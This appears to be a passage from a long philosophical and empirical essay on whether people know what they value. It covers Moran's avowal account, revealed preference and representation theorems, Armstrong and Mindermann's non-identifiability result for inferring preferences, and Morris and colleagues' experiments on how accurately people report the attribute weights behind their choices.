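*Distinctive substantial self-knowledge and the possibility of self-improvement* (2023) disputes that substantial self-knowledge depends on evidence in this way. It argues that such knowledge is often distinctive in the way trivial self-knowledge seems to be, and uses the desire for a second child as an example.

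### Deciding what to value

Moran's book *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), which both Lawlor and Cassam criticise, starts from how people ordinarily answer questions about their own beliefs. If someone asks a woman whether she thinks there will be a third world war, she thinks about international politics. She doesn't look for evidence about her own mind, as she might look for evidence about her brother's if asked what he believes. She answers a question about her belief by answering a question about the world, which philosophers call transparency.

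Moran explains transparency by separating two questions that the same words can express. Someone who says "I don't know what I want" may have a desire she can't identify, or she may not have decided. If she is trying to identify a desire, her question is what Moran calls theoretical, and she answers it by discovering a fact about herself. If she is trying to decide, her question is deliberative, and she answers it by making a commitment. In Lawlor's example of the deliberative question, someone who asks herself whether she fears unemployment can consider whether it is something to be feared, and if she concludes that it is, she does fear it.

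Asked in this way, "What do I value?" is a question about what is worth valuing. The renter can look back over the flats she has taken and work out how much light seems to have mattered to her. Or she can think about what light would do for her days at home and decide how much weight to give it. If she then says "I value light", her statement is an avowal. Its authority resembles that of someone announcing a decision, rather than someone with better evidence about herself, because how much weight she gives light is partly up to her.

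Moran argues that many attitudes should respond to reasons, though he does not think that people can adopt beliefs or desires at will, or that they usually reach them by explicit reasoning. Hunger can simply come over a person, but a desire to change jobs depends on what she thinks the new job would be like. If she learns that it involves heavier work in a more toxic environment, she should stop wanting it. She could try to keep the desire by some technique, as she might train herself to like olives, but she would then be managing the desire rather than basing it on what she thinks of the job.

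Moran illustrates the difference between the two stances with an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A gambler has resolved to stop. His resolution settles what he will do when he considers his reasons for stopping, but when he considers himself as a psychologist would, it is only one fact about a man who has broken many resolutions, and he wonders how strong it is. If he needs a prediction to reassure him that he will stay away from the casino, he has already begun to waver. More evidence about himself can't strengthen the resolution, because it lasts only as long as he stands by it.

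Moran does not conclude that the gambler should ignore his record. Someone who says "I'm going to bed at midnight" is announcing an intention, and "you never keep such resolutions" does not contradict it. But she has also told her listener what will happen, so she cannot reply, "I never keep such resolutions, but I'm going to bed at midnight." The gambler would be equally evasive if he told his family that they know the odds of a relapse as well as he does and should plan accordingly.

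The theoretical question calls for a descriptive account, and people often answer the deliberative question with a first-principles account. But a first-principles account does not always settle the deliberative question, because a person can judge that an attitude would be best without adopting it. Moran distinguishes this kind of appraisal from deliberation, which ends in the attitude itself. If the renter agrees that nobody should spend more than a third of their income on housing but feels no inclination to follow the rule, she has stated a principle without avowing an attitude. If she does commit herself to the rule, her statement also describes her, because she now holds the attitude. Listeners therefore have some excuse for hearing a principle as a description, and if the commitment shapes her later choices, her statement will have helped to make that description true.

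### When attitudes do not follow reasons

Moran's way of answering describes a person's attitudes correctly only if they follow her view of the reasons. In another chapter, *Psychological Rationalism*, Cassam argues that the gap between real people and perfectly rational ones, which he calls "the Disparity", is wide enough to make it hard for people to discover their attitudes by working out what those attitudes should be.

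*Predictably Irrational?*, also by Cassam, gives the example of someone who is afraid of a spider in her bathtub although she knows that she has no reason to fear it. If she answered the question "Am I afraid?" by asking whether there was anything to fear, she would wrongly say no. In a second example, Karen's test results lead her to believe that she is good at science and music but not at history or philosophy. She keeps this belief even after learning that she received the wrong results.

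Karen is a weaker counterexample than the spider case. The evidence no longer supports her belief, but she hasn't noticed that she should revise it. If she asked herself whether she was good at science, she would probably say yes, which is what she believes. Moran's method fails to reveal her belief only if it requires her to work out what an ideally rational person would believe. If she only has to consider the question as she sees it, she reports her belief correctly, however badly founded it is. The spider case is a problem on either reading, because the woman's fear conflicts with her own judgment.

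Moran accepts that such cases exist. He presents transparency as a standard that rational people should meet but can fall short of, and he says that someone with a fear like this has to learn about it in some other way. This protects his account of what it is to speak for one's own attitudes. It helps a listener less, because she needs to know how often a speaker's values follow his reasons, and she cannot learn that from the fact that they should.

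Cassam also objects that Moran's method is itself a form of inference. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Cassam on inferentialism*, note that he thinks this is the best way to interpret Moran. On this reading, the renter concludes that she ought to want light, assumes that she generally wants what she ought to, and infers that she wants light. Cassam compares her to a worker who makes models of Buckingham Palace, each meant to have 27 windows. The worker may know without looking that the latest model has 27, but only because she knows how many she was trying to make and that her models usually turn out as she intends.

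Moran's example of the gambler suggests an answer. Someone who treats her own conclusion as evidence, and then wonders whether her desires will go along with it, has not finished making up her mind. This is convincing at the moment of decision, when it would be odd for the renter to look for signs that she had decided. But values are supposed to last. Cassam points out that if someone asks Katherine a few days later whether she wants another child, she can remember her earlier answer, but she also has to assume she hasn't changed her mind. An avowal may give the renter immediate knowledge of what she is committed to now, but to know that light will still matter to her next year, she needs a reason to think her commitments last.

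Lawlor objects that Moran conflates the question of what a person wants with the question of what to want. Katherine could decide that a second child would be good and find that she doesn't want one, or she could want one and decide, for good reasons, not to have it. She may even need to know what she wants before she can decide, since her desire is one of the things she has to consider. Someone who always determined what she wanted by deciding what to want would have trouble discovering that she wanted something unwise.

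### The problem of estrangement

Moran begins his reply to inferentialists with the example of a patient in therapy. Her analyst tells her that she feels betrayed by someone, and the evidence convinces her. But when she thinks about that person and what he did, she doesn't judge that he betrayed her. She can report the feeling but can't express it as her own view of him, and Moran says the information might as well be about someone else. Even perfect and immediate knowledge of everything in her mind wouldn't help, because she would still only be observing an attitude that ought to depend on what she thinks of him.

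Cassam answers that people can infer an attitude and also endorse it. Katherine learns from her dreams and fantasies that she wants another child, and the depth of the desire may make it feel more fully hers. She can still ask whether there is good reason to have a child, and she may change her mind. Cassam also argues that reasoning can itself estrange people from their desires. He imagines a woman who has never wanted children but worries that she will regret not having any. She convinces herself that she ought to have a child, and perhaps comes to want one. The desire feels alien to her because it comes from an argument and doesn't fit her sense of who she is.

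These cases show that a person can infer an attitude without being alienated from it. They do not show that inference is enough to make the attitude her own, which Moran denies. When Katherine infers that she wants a child and then stands by that desire, only the inference is a discovery. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether inferring an attitude or standing by it counts as ordinary self-knowledge. That matters less to a listener, who can ask separately whether a speaker has described herself correctly and whether she will stand by what she says.

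### Someone who avows generosity and rarely gives

Suppose Nora, who is well off, sincerely says she values generosity. Over the past year, friends and charities have asked her for help twenty times, and she has given once.

An inferentialist would tell Nora to include that record in her evidence, along with what she thinks and feels when people ask. If she wants to give and pictures what the money could do, but refuses because she is afraid of running short and then thinks about the refusal for days, the best explanation may be that she does value generosity but anxiety about money usually overrides it. If she feels only irritation at being asked, but enjoys imagining her friends praising her kindness, she probably values a reputation for generosity. Nora might be able to tell these possibilities apart, but an observer with only the record of twenty requests could not.

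She might also choose the more flattering explanation. Guilt after a refusal could come from fear of disapproval, just as Katherine's longing could be for her son as a baby. Knowing what she feels also might not make her better at predicting what she will do. Whichever explanation is right, the safest forecast is that she will refuse the next request, and a friend who has watched her refuse nineteen times could predict that more confidently than Nora could.

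Moran would have Nora think about people who need help and whether helping them is worth the cost. If she concludes that it is and commits herself to giving, her statement that she values generosity expresses that commitment, and her record alone does not contradict it. But she can't dismiss the record as only about the past, because her commitment is supposed to affect what she does. She also can't just say that she will probably go on refusing, as though her giving were not up to her.

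For Cassam, Nora may be like the woman with the spider, with desires that do not follow her own judgment. Whether her avowal is then false depends partly on what "value" means. If valuing generosity means usually being moved to give, she is wrong about herself. Cassam also mentions the philosopher David Lewis's definition, that to value something is to desire to desire it. Nora could value generosity in this sense by wishing that she wanted to give more, while hardly ever giving. The opposite case is also possible. According to Gertler, Cassam holds that generosity can guide a person's actions without her ever thinking that she is generous or values generosity. A charity could rely on such a person even though she would not avow generosity as a value.

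Nora's mistake about herself may also do harm. Gertler discusses Cassam's claim that unkindness is worse in someone who believes she is kind, and suggests this may be because the belief makes her less likely to try to change. She adds that this applies only if the person values kindness. Someone who was proud of being unkind would not improve by learning the truth. Likewise, evidence about her giving would be a reason for Nora to change only if she is committed to generosity, and without that evidence she might not realise that she needed to change.

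A friend could therefore learn a lot by showing Nora the list of twenty requests. If she is dismayed and starts to give, her avowal expressed a real commitment, although it described her past behaviour poorly. If she reconsiders and says she cares less about generosity than she had thought, she has corrected the description. But if she accepts that the list is accurate, repeats that she values generosity and keeps refusing without discomfort, then even by Moran's standard she has probably only judged that generosity is good, and has not decided to be generous.

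## Do choices settle what someone values?

Nora's friend used a record of her choices to check what she said about herself. Researchers do much the same when they fit attribute weights to a person's choices and score the person's self-report against those weights. Both treat the choices as the standard, so they count the report as wrong if it disagrees with the choices.

For some economists, choices settle what someone values by definition. In revealed preference theory, a preference is only a pattern in what someone chooses or would choose, so a woman who says she prefers tea but always takes coffee has misreported her preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead regard a preference as a judgment that one option is better than another. Such a judgment helps explain choices but is distinct from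 them, so a person's report of a preference can be true even when their choices don't match it. Some philosophers still defend revealed preference theory, at least for use in empirical economics.

### Choosing as if to maximise something

Representation theorems seem to support inferring values from choices. These are mathematical results about when an observer can describe someone as maximising a quantity that decision theorists call utility. In the simplest one, a person has finitely many options, can compare any two of them, and has transitive preferences, meaning that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. An observer can then rank all the options and assign them any numbers that match the ranking, with higher numbers for the options she prefers.

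In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used preferences between lotteries to obtain more informative numbers. In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if her preferences over lotteries also meet two further conditions, she always favours the lottery with the highest expected utility, and only the zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to choices without stated odds. In his version, the preferences also determine probabilities, which decision theorists usually interpret as the person's beliefs.

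All of these theorems show that a certain description fits, but not that the person has those utilities in mind or in any other sense chooses by them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his dispositions to act unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how, yet he keeps protecting her. Savage's theorem still assigns him his old utilities, so if he confessed that he wanted her in danger, an observer who trusted the theorem would wrongly disbelieve him.

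One could reply that such a split between desire and action is psychologically impossible, or that it makes no sense to call something a desire if it doesn't affect what a person does. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this adds an assumption about how minds work that the theorem doesn't supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* offers a more modest reply, that if someone chooses exactly as a maximiser with certain beliefs and desires would, the best explanation may be that she has them. This is reasonable when no other explanation does as well. But *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses several representations that determine the same preferences but are not all psychologically equivalent, and choices alone don't favour one over another in such cases.

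The theorems also don't identify the procedure behind the choices. Clifton and a co-author, who work on AI safety, emphasise this when discussing arguments that rational agents must behave like maximisers. Someone can meet the requirements of those arguments without ever writing down a probability or a utility. The probabilities that make sense of her decisions afterwards may have nothing to do with the beliefs she consciously endorses.

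Many people's choices do not even meet the conditions. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example. In the encyclopedia's version, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 34% chance of $2,400, and many of the same people take the $2,500 gamble. Give winning nothing a utility of 0. The first choice implies that

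u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400), and so 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500).

The second choice implies the reverse, so no set of utilities fits both.

An observer can restore consistency by describing the outcomes differently. Perhaps winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than winning nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail. If so, these are different outcomes and the contradiction disappears. But according to the encyclopedia, a suitable description can make almost any preferences look rational, and then the theory rules nothing out. Someone has to decide which differences between outcomes matter to the chooser. The obvious way to find out is to ask her, but her testimony then becomes part of the standard used to judge it.

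### The same choices with opposite values

Computer scientists face this problem when they try to build AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The usual approach assumes that people choose well apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both their values and how competently they pursue them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

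Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person's values by a reward function, R, which gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. A second function, the planner p, turns values into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and bad habits. Its output is a policy, π, which specifies what she would do in every possible situation. A reward function and planner are together compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π. They generously assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

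Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Since this planner would produce the same behaviour under any set of values, the behaviour rules none of them out.

Suppose a waiter has a lemon cake and a chocolate cake and offers them one at a time, in random order. Ann, Beth and Cara each always take whichever cake he offers first. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three simple pairs that fit any policy, which apply here as follows.

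| Person | Value of taking the first cake | Value of taking the second cake | How she gets from values to a choice | What she could truthfully say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever she values most | "I like to have the first one." |
| Beth | 0 | 0 | Takes the first cake out of habit, whatever its value | "I don't mind which I have." |
| Cara | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever she values least | "I'd rather have the second one." |

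All three women behave the same way. Someone who wanted to help them should let Ann take the first cake, but stop Cara and give her the second. It would make no difference to Beth which one she got. A person can also act from habit and have stronger values than Beth's. A fourth woman might love chocolate and still take the lemon cake half the time because she never considers which one she is being handed.

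More varied choices would not settle the matter on their own. The waiter could charge extra for the first cake and see who pays. If Ann pays and Beth doesn't, he has learned something, provided he assumes that people don't pay out of habit. Without that assumption, he only has more actions to explain, and the theorem already covers every action in every situation.

Most people would dismiss Cara as absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple hypotheses, as scientists often do, doesn't rule Cara out. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair must contain enough information to generate the policy, and the pairs in the table contain little else, so they are close to the simplest explanations possible. Any sensible account of someone's values and biases can also be turned into its opposite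 by adding two minus signs, one to the values and one to the planner, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact reverse. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest program.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the true account is probably more complicated than the absurd ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

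The logistic model of the renter's choices has the same gap, because the data determine only the product of β and each weight. Weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 with β = 1 fit her choices exactly as well as weights of −0.6, −0.1 and −0.3 with β = −1. On the second reading, she dislikes cheap, bright, convenient flats but tends to choose them by mistake. Researchers exclude this reading by assuming that β is positive, which means that people tend to choose what they value. This assumption is sensible, but it can't be established from any set of choices.

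Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which values people are likely to have. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share such assumptions. The result therefore does not rule out inferring values from choices. But a fitted value depends on assumptions as well as choices, so when it conflicts with a self-report, the assumptions may be wrong.

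Reversed values are a mathematical extreme, but milder versions of the problem are common. Nora could be refusing because she is indifferent to generosity or because she is anxious about money. Choosing between these explanations requires a view about how much anxiety can distort what people do.

### Looking inside the chooser

If behaviour isn't enough, an observer might examine the process that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confident betting that he has the winning hand. Her values in the second case are the exact opposite of those in the first. An observer who could see that Alice had estimated her chances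 from the cards and called because they were better than even would conclude that she wanted the money. But the observer would first have to know which part of her thinking was the estimate.

Armstrong developed this approach in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, a series of posts from 2018. His example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number that someone has just seen affects her judgment. A shopper sees a random whole number n between 0 and 99 and then says how much she would pay for an object X. Her answer is

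H(n, X) = ¾V(X) + ¼n

where V(X) is her valuation of the object without the number. If she values a book at $20, she offers $35 after seeing the number 80, but only $16 after seeing the number 4.

Most people would call this a bias, but the formula also fits someone who enjoys naming prices close to numbers she has recently heard. Armstrong suggests checking where the number enters her thinking. Suppose V combines how much she needs the object, how she feels about it and how it compares with similar objects. A random number has no bearing on her needs or on what similar objects are worth, so it is an error if it enters through either of those. If it enters through her feelings, it could conceivably be something she values. Armstrong accepts that this still requires normative assumptions and admits that he has no principled reason for them except that they give the right answer in this example.

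Armstrong looks for a better reason in the shopper's model of herself. When she plans ahead, she predicts her offer without accounting for the random number. In a later post of *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, he proposes that this self-model may describe her values correctly even though it is wrong about her behaviour. If she predicts that she will offer $20 for the book and then offers $35, the book may still be worth $20 to her.

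This would make self-reports important, since a person's account of herself could determine which influences on her choices count as values. But a self-model can omit something for more than one reason. The shopper may leave out the number because she has never noticed its effect, and then the omission doesn't show that she rejects it. Nora might likewise leave out her wish for praise. If her values are whatever she models herself as having, that wish is only a bias, however much it drives her. The definition would also mean she couldn't be wrong about her values as long as she sincerely reported her self-model.

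Armstrong's second version of the example avoids part of this problem. The shopper prevents her future self from seeing the number whenever she knows about its effect, and does nothing when she doesn't know. Her response to learning about the influence is much better evidence that she regards it as a bias, and it resembles Railton's test of whether Juan would change his life if he came to think it indefensible.

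It is not conclusive evidence, though, because blocking the number is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. A more realistic worry is that people can disown things they actually value. Someone whose parents taught her that novels are a waste of time might lock hers in a cupboard and call her love of them a weakness. Her self-model would then classify a real source of value as a bias, and her precautions would be consistent with that mistake.

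People also change their minds about what to disown. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps revising his view of whether it satisfies his real preferences, even though the experience of taking it stays the same. Armstrong replied that it is indeterminate in principle whether some drives are values or biases, but that people can make good judgments in practice. His paper with Mindermann cites evidence of the same instability. Some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after researchers discussed Allais's gambles with them and argued for one of the answers. Other studies found that how people assess their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

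### Why economists distrust some choices

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, the behavioural economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, which make sense of what someone did, from normative preferences, which represent that person's actual interests. They identify five conditions that tend to make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, lack of experience, marketing, and choices whose costs and benefits come at different times.

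Defaults have a very large effect on what people choose. At four American companies, when new employees had to sign up for the retirement savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after starting work. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan. Automatic enrolment is unlikely to have doubled the number of people who valued saving. When one firm required employees to choose either way, enrolment was between the rates for the two defaults, somewhat closer to the rate for automatic enrolment.

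Complexity and inexperience have smaller but similar effects. Participation in savings plans falls by 1.5 to 2 percentage points for every ten extra funds offered. New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes someone about a third less likely to pay it again the next month. Beshears and colleagues conclude that most of these people hadn't yet learned to manage the account, not that they were willing to pay $30 for the convenience of paying late. Marketing helps explain why some investors pay many times more than others for index funds that are practically the same.

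Timing can make one person's choices contradict each other. Suppose an investment takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit a period later, and a woman gives future effort and benefits half the weight of present ones. Well in advance, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the investment is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1 to her and she plans to make it. When the time comes, the effort is immediate and the investment is worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, so she doesn't make it. An economist who infers what she wants only from her later choices is favoring her preference at that time over the conflicting one she showed in advance.

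Self-reports can help in such cases. At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those said they would raise their contributions within two months, and almost none did. Economists have traditionally dismissed such statements as mere talk, and some of the employees may have given the answer that sounded respectable. Beshears and colleagues reply that people also choose things to make an impression, and that a good model should explain both what people do and what they say. In their example, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year while trying to. Although those smokers started again, their attempts make it hard to dismiss the wish to quit as mere talk.

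Beshears and colleagues assume that people's mistakes conceal their true interests. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this view treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In one experiment they discuss, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which price is the mistake. In another, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. Infante and colleagues see no reason to suppose that these workers truly wanted the healthy snack.

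They accept that some mistakes are clear, such as a household paying more than it needs to for identical electricity. But if a student has no settled valuation of the mug, she cannot misreport it. She may have to make up her mind when asked what it is worth to her, as Moran thinks people often do. Neither $3.12 nor $7.12 would then be a fair standard for her answer.

### When a report and a record disagree

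The renter said that light mattered most to her, but her choices gave rent six times the weight of light. How strongly those choices count against her claim depends on how she made them. If she has rented several flats, compared each with real alternatives, and is satisfied with all of them in hindsight, her claim has little support left. If she hurriedly took the first flat available each time and has regretted every dark room, her claim may be a better guide to her values than her choices are. Both judgments rely partly on what she says about her satisfaction or regret, and on the assumption that regret is a sign of a mistake.

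If the model fits well, the mismatch is much stronger evidence against a claim about the choices themselves, such as that light counted for half in them, whatever her deeper values or regrets. If the waiter asked Ann, Beth and Cara what they wanted, they would give different answers, and all could be right. If he asked what determined which cake they took, each should say it was the order in which he offered the cakes.

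## Do choosers know the weights behind their choices?

The renter thought light mattered most to her, but she gave rent six times the weight of light in her choices. She is invented, so her case can't show how often real people misjudge their own weights. Morris and colleagues measured this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies, matching the US population for age, race and gender, and kept between 235 and 251 per study after excluding careless and incomplete responses.

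### How accurate the reports were

Participants in two of the studies chose between homes to rent. A table showed how each pair of homes compared on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Each person made 100 choices and had to wait seven seconds before each one. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not warn them that they would have to report it. One study gave everyone the same pairs, while the other generated new pairs for each person in case the results depended on the original set. In a third study, participants chose between real films that varied in plot, dialogue and cinematography, and then had to watch the trailer for one they had picked.

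Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. This scale might feel unnatural to someone who had ignored eight of the nine, so participants also ticked the attributes they had cared about and named the one they had used most. Either before or after these ratings, they read everyday descriptions of three shortcuts and said how well each matched what they had done. The shortcuts were choosing by a single attribute, giving every attribute that matters the same weight, and noting only which option is better on each attribute. Some shortcuts can be combined, so there were six possible methods, including the full weighted sum.

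For each person, Morris and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine weights that best fitted the choices.

| Measure | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported with fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
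| Average for each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who named the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

By comparison, the renter would score −0.56 on her three attributes, because she gave the highest rating to the one that counted least. Most participants scored far higher, and Morris and colleagues note that most earlier studies of this kind of choice found much lower accuracy.

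About half of the participants in the home studies, and 15% in the film study, used only one attribute. They could get a perfect correlation just by naming that attribute, and most of them could name it. Excluding them lowers the average correlations only slightly, so they do not account for most of the result. Participants also knew more than which attributes they had ignored, since they could tell their three most important attributes apart, though less well for films.

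Reported weights can be wrong even when they correlate highly with the fitted ones. Suppose the renter had reported weights of 0.44 for rent, 0.24 for light and 0.32 for commute. Their correlation with the fitted weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 would be a perfect 1, because each gap between the reported weights is 40% of the corresponding gap between the fitted ones. But she would be reporting that rent counts less than twice as much as light, when it counts six times as much. If two flats had the same commute, and one was three points better on rent but six points worse on light, she would choose that one, while her reported weights would predict that she would choose the other.

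Morris and colleagues also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, it was 0.13 and 0.12 in the home studies and 0.21 in the film study. Most of the weights were probably positive, since most people prefer a better kitchen to a worse one, so these gaps matter more than they would if the weights covered the whole scale. A letting agent could use someone's reported weights to decide which flats to show them, but not to predict a close choice between two flats.

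People knew less about the method they used to choose. Between 35% and 47% identified it correctly, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. A person might know that size mattered most to her without knowing whether she had considered how much bigger one home was or only which was bigger. This can matter for prediction, because the renter's choice between flats A and C depended on her method as well as her weights.

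Before publishing, the researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. The scientists' forecast for method was almost exactly right, at 36%. For weights, they expected an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average of 0.32. The forecasts suggest that many researchers had come to assume that people know little about why they choose, though they aren't evidence of how much people do know. In a 2014 reply to their critics, Newell and Shanks had already objected to treating all decision making as unconscious until proven otherwise.

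Accuracy also varied widely between people, from near perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is noise, since a correlation across nine numbers is imprecise. Differences in choice method, model fit and how well people understood the questions explained at most 27% of it. Morris and colleagues also gave participants an attention test, a reasoning test and questionnaires about their insight into themselves. None of these reliably predicted accuracy, so asking people how well they know themselves is not a reliable way to identify the accurate reporters.

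### What paid observers got wrong

Someone could report her weights accurately without looking inward. She might infer them from what her choices had in common, or from general beliefs about what people want in a home. Morris and colleagues tested these possibilities by pairing each of about 420 new participants, called observers, with a chooser from one of the earlier studies. The observers saw all 100 pairs of options that the chooser had seen. For each pair, they learned after seven seconds which option the chooser had taken, and they had to click on it themselves. They then answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and method. Only the observers could earn a bonus for accuracy.

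Observers still did worse. Their average correlation with the fitted weights was 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes, at about 0.63, and 0.25 lower for films, at about 0.32. Choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in fitted weights as observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films. Choosers were also more likely to name the right method.

Nisbett and Wilson had asked for this comparison with observers, but this test is harder than theirs because these observers had the chooser's complete record. The researchers also scored each report against that person's own weights, so they could detect knowledge that the group averages in the study of job applicants would have hidden. If choosers had relied only on the record and common beliefs, observers with the same record and a financial incentive should have matched them. The choosers must have known something else,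 and Morris and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the choosers had direct access to how they were choosing.

The observers failed even though the record contained the information they needed. The researchers fitted the weights to those same 100 choices, so a statistician could have recovered them without asking anyone. But people cannot run a regression in their heads, and choosers are no better at it than observers. A film service with 100 of a customer's choices may therefore have little need for her self-report, but a friend who has watched her make the same choices would learn a lot by asking.

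The source of the choosers' extra knowledge is harder to identify. They might have remembered homes they had rented before, or applied a theory about themselves, such as "I would really hate a small home." Morris and colleagues give three reasons to doubt both explanations. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, although they should have had better memories and theories. The tables of attributes were also unlike the choices people had probably made before, which would have made memories and theories from those choices harder to apply. And observers who resembled their chooser demographically were no more accurate than other observers. This last finding is the weakest evidence, because a theory about oneself can be quite personal, and there is no reason to expect a stranger of the same age and gender to share it.

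An inferentialist could explain the result differently. While choosing, a participant may have thought "too noisy" or felt a slight pull towards the bigger kitchen. If she later inferred her weights from these thoughts and feelings, she would estimate them more accurately than any observer, just as Katherine can know more than her friend Melissa about whether she wants another child. Carruthers could say much the same, since he allows that people interpret their own inner speech. The experiment is therefore good evidence of privileged access, but it doesn't show whether participants observe their own decision process or interpret the thoughts that accompany it.

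Some participants may also have settled on a rule early. The researchers had told everyone to pay attention to how they chose, and a person faced with 100 tables of nine attributes has good reason to simplify. If she decided after ten choices to go by size, she could report her rule accurately just by remembering that decision. But she may not follow a rule she can state when she chooses a friend or a job.

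Morris and colleagues suggest experiments that could narrow down the explanations. Subtle visual cues can change how much weight people give an attribute, in ways they probably wouldn't predict. If people could accurately report such a change, neither memory nor a theory about themselves would easily explain how they did so. Researchers could also guide some participants to attend to their own thinking as they choose. More accurate reports, without better theories or inferences, would be further evidence for introspection.

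The results bear on Ericsson and Simon's account but do not simply confirm it. On that account, instructions to pay attention should have made participants' reports more accurate, but asking general questions after 100 choices should have made them less accurate. One possible reason for the participants' success is that the table put every attribute into words before each choice. A renter viewing a real flat has no such list, so she may not notice what is influencing her. The stakes were also low, and people may weigh real homes differently from imaginary ones. The accuracy that Morris and colleagues found is evidence of what people can know about their choices in favourable conditions.

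### Why older studies found less self-knowledge

In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists who compared reported and fitted weights often concluded that people had poor insight. They usually studied small groups of undergraduates, whose choices had no real consequences. According to Morris and colleagues, they also made a more basic mistake by assuming that everyone used the full weighted sum.

People can know how they choose and still report weights that differ from those fitted to their choices. Suppose a man always chooses the cheapest flat and ignores everything else. A researcher asks him to divide 100 points among nine attributes. The accurate answer is 100 for price, but the long list makes a more balanced answer seem appropriate, so he gives price 40 points and spreads the rest among the others. The researcher compares these numbers with the fitted weights and wrongly concludes that he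 doesn't know how he chooses. The fitted weights can also be wrong. If a woman notes only which option is better on each attribute, a model that assumes she uses the exact amounts may estimate her weights badly, and then even a perfect report will look wrong.

*Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979) found a pattern consistent with this. It compared two ways of reproducing people's judgments, one using weights that researchers fitted by regression and the other using weights that people stated. The regression models were more accurate overall, which is unsurprising because researchers fitted them to the judgments themselves. How closely the two sets of predictions matched depended strongly on how people described their approach. When people described an essentially linear approach, in which each feature simply adds to or subtracts from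 the total, the predictions were very similar. The match was poorer when people said that the importance of one feature depended on another, as when a long commute matters more if the flat is also dark. A weighted sum cannot represent such an approach, so a poor match is weak evidence that these people misunderstood themselves.

Morris and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using six fitting methods and asking about weights in three formats. But their models also assumed that attributes do not interact. They argue that any misfit adds noise and lowers the correlations, so their estimates of accuracy would be a minimum. This is reasonable if the misfit is unrelated to how people describe themselves.

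The participants in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments were still wrong about what had influenced them. Those experiments mostly concerned influences that people had no reason to consider relevant, such as a list of memorised words or the position of a pair of stockings. Morris and colleagues instead asked about attributes that participants were shown and were trying to weigh. People can know how much they cared about the size of a home without knowing that they tend to favour whichever home appears on the right.

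### Reported and revealed generosity

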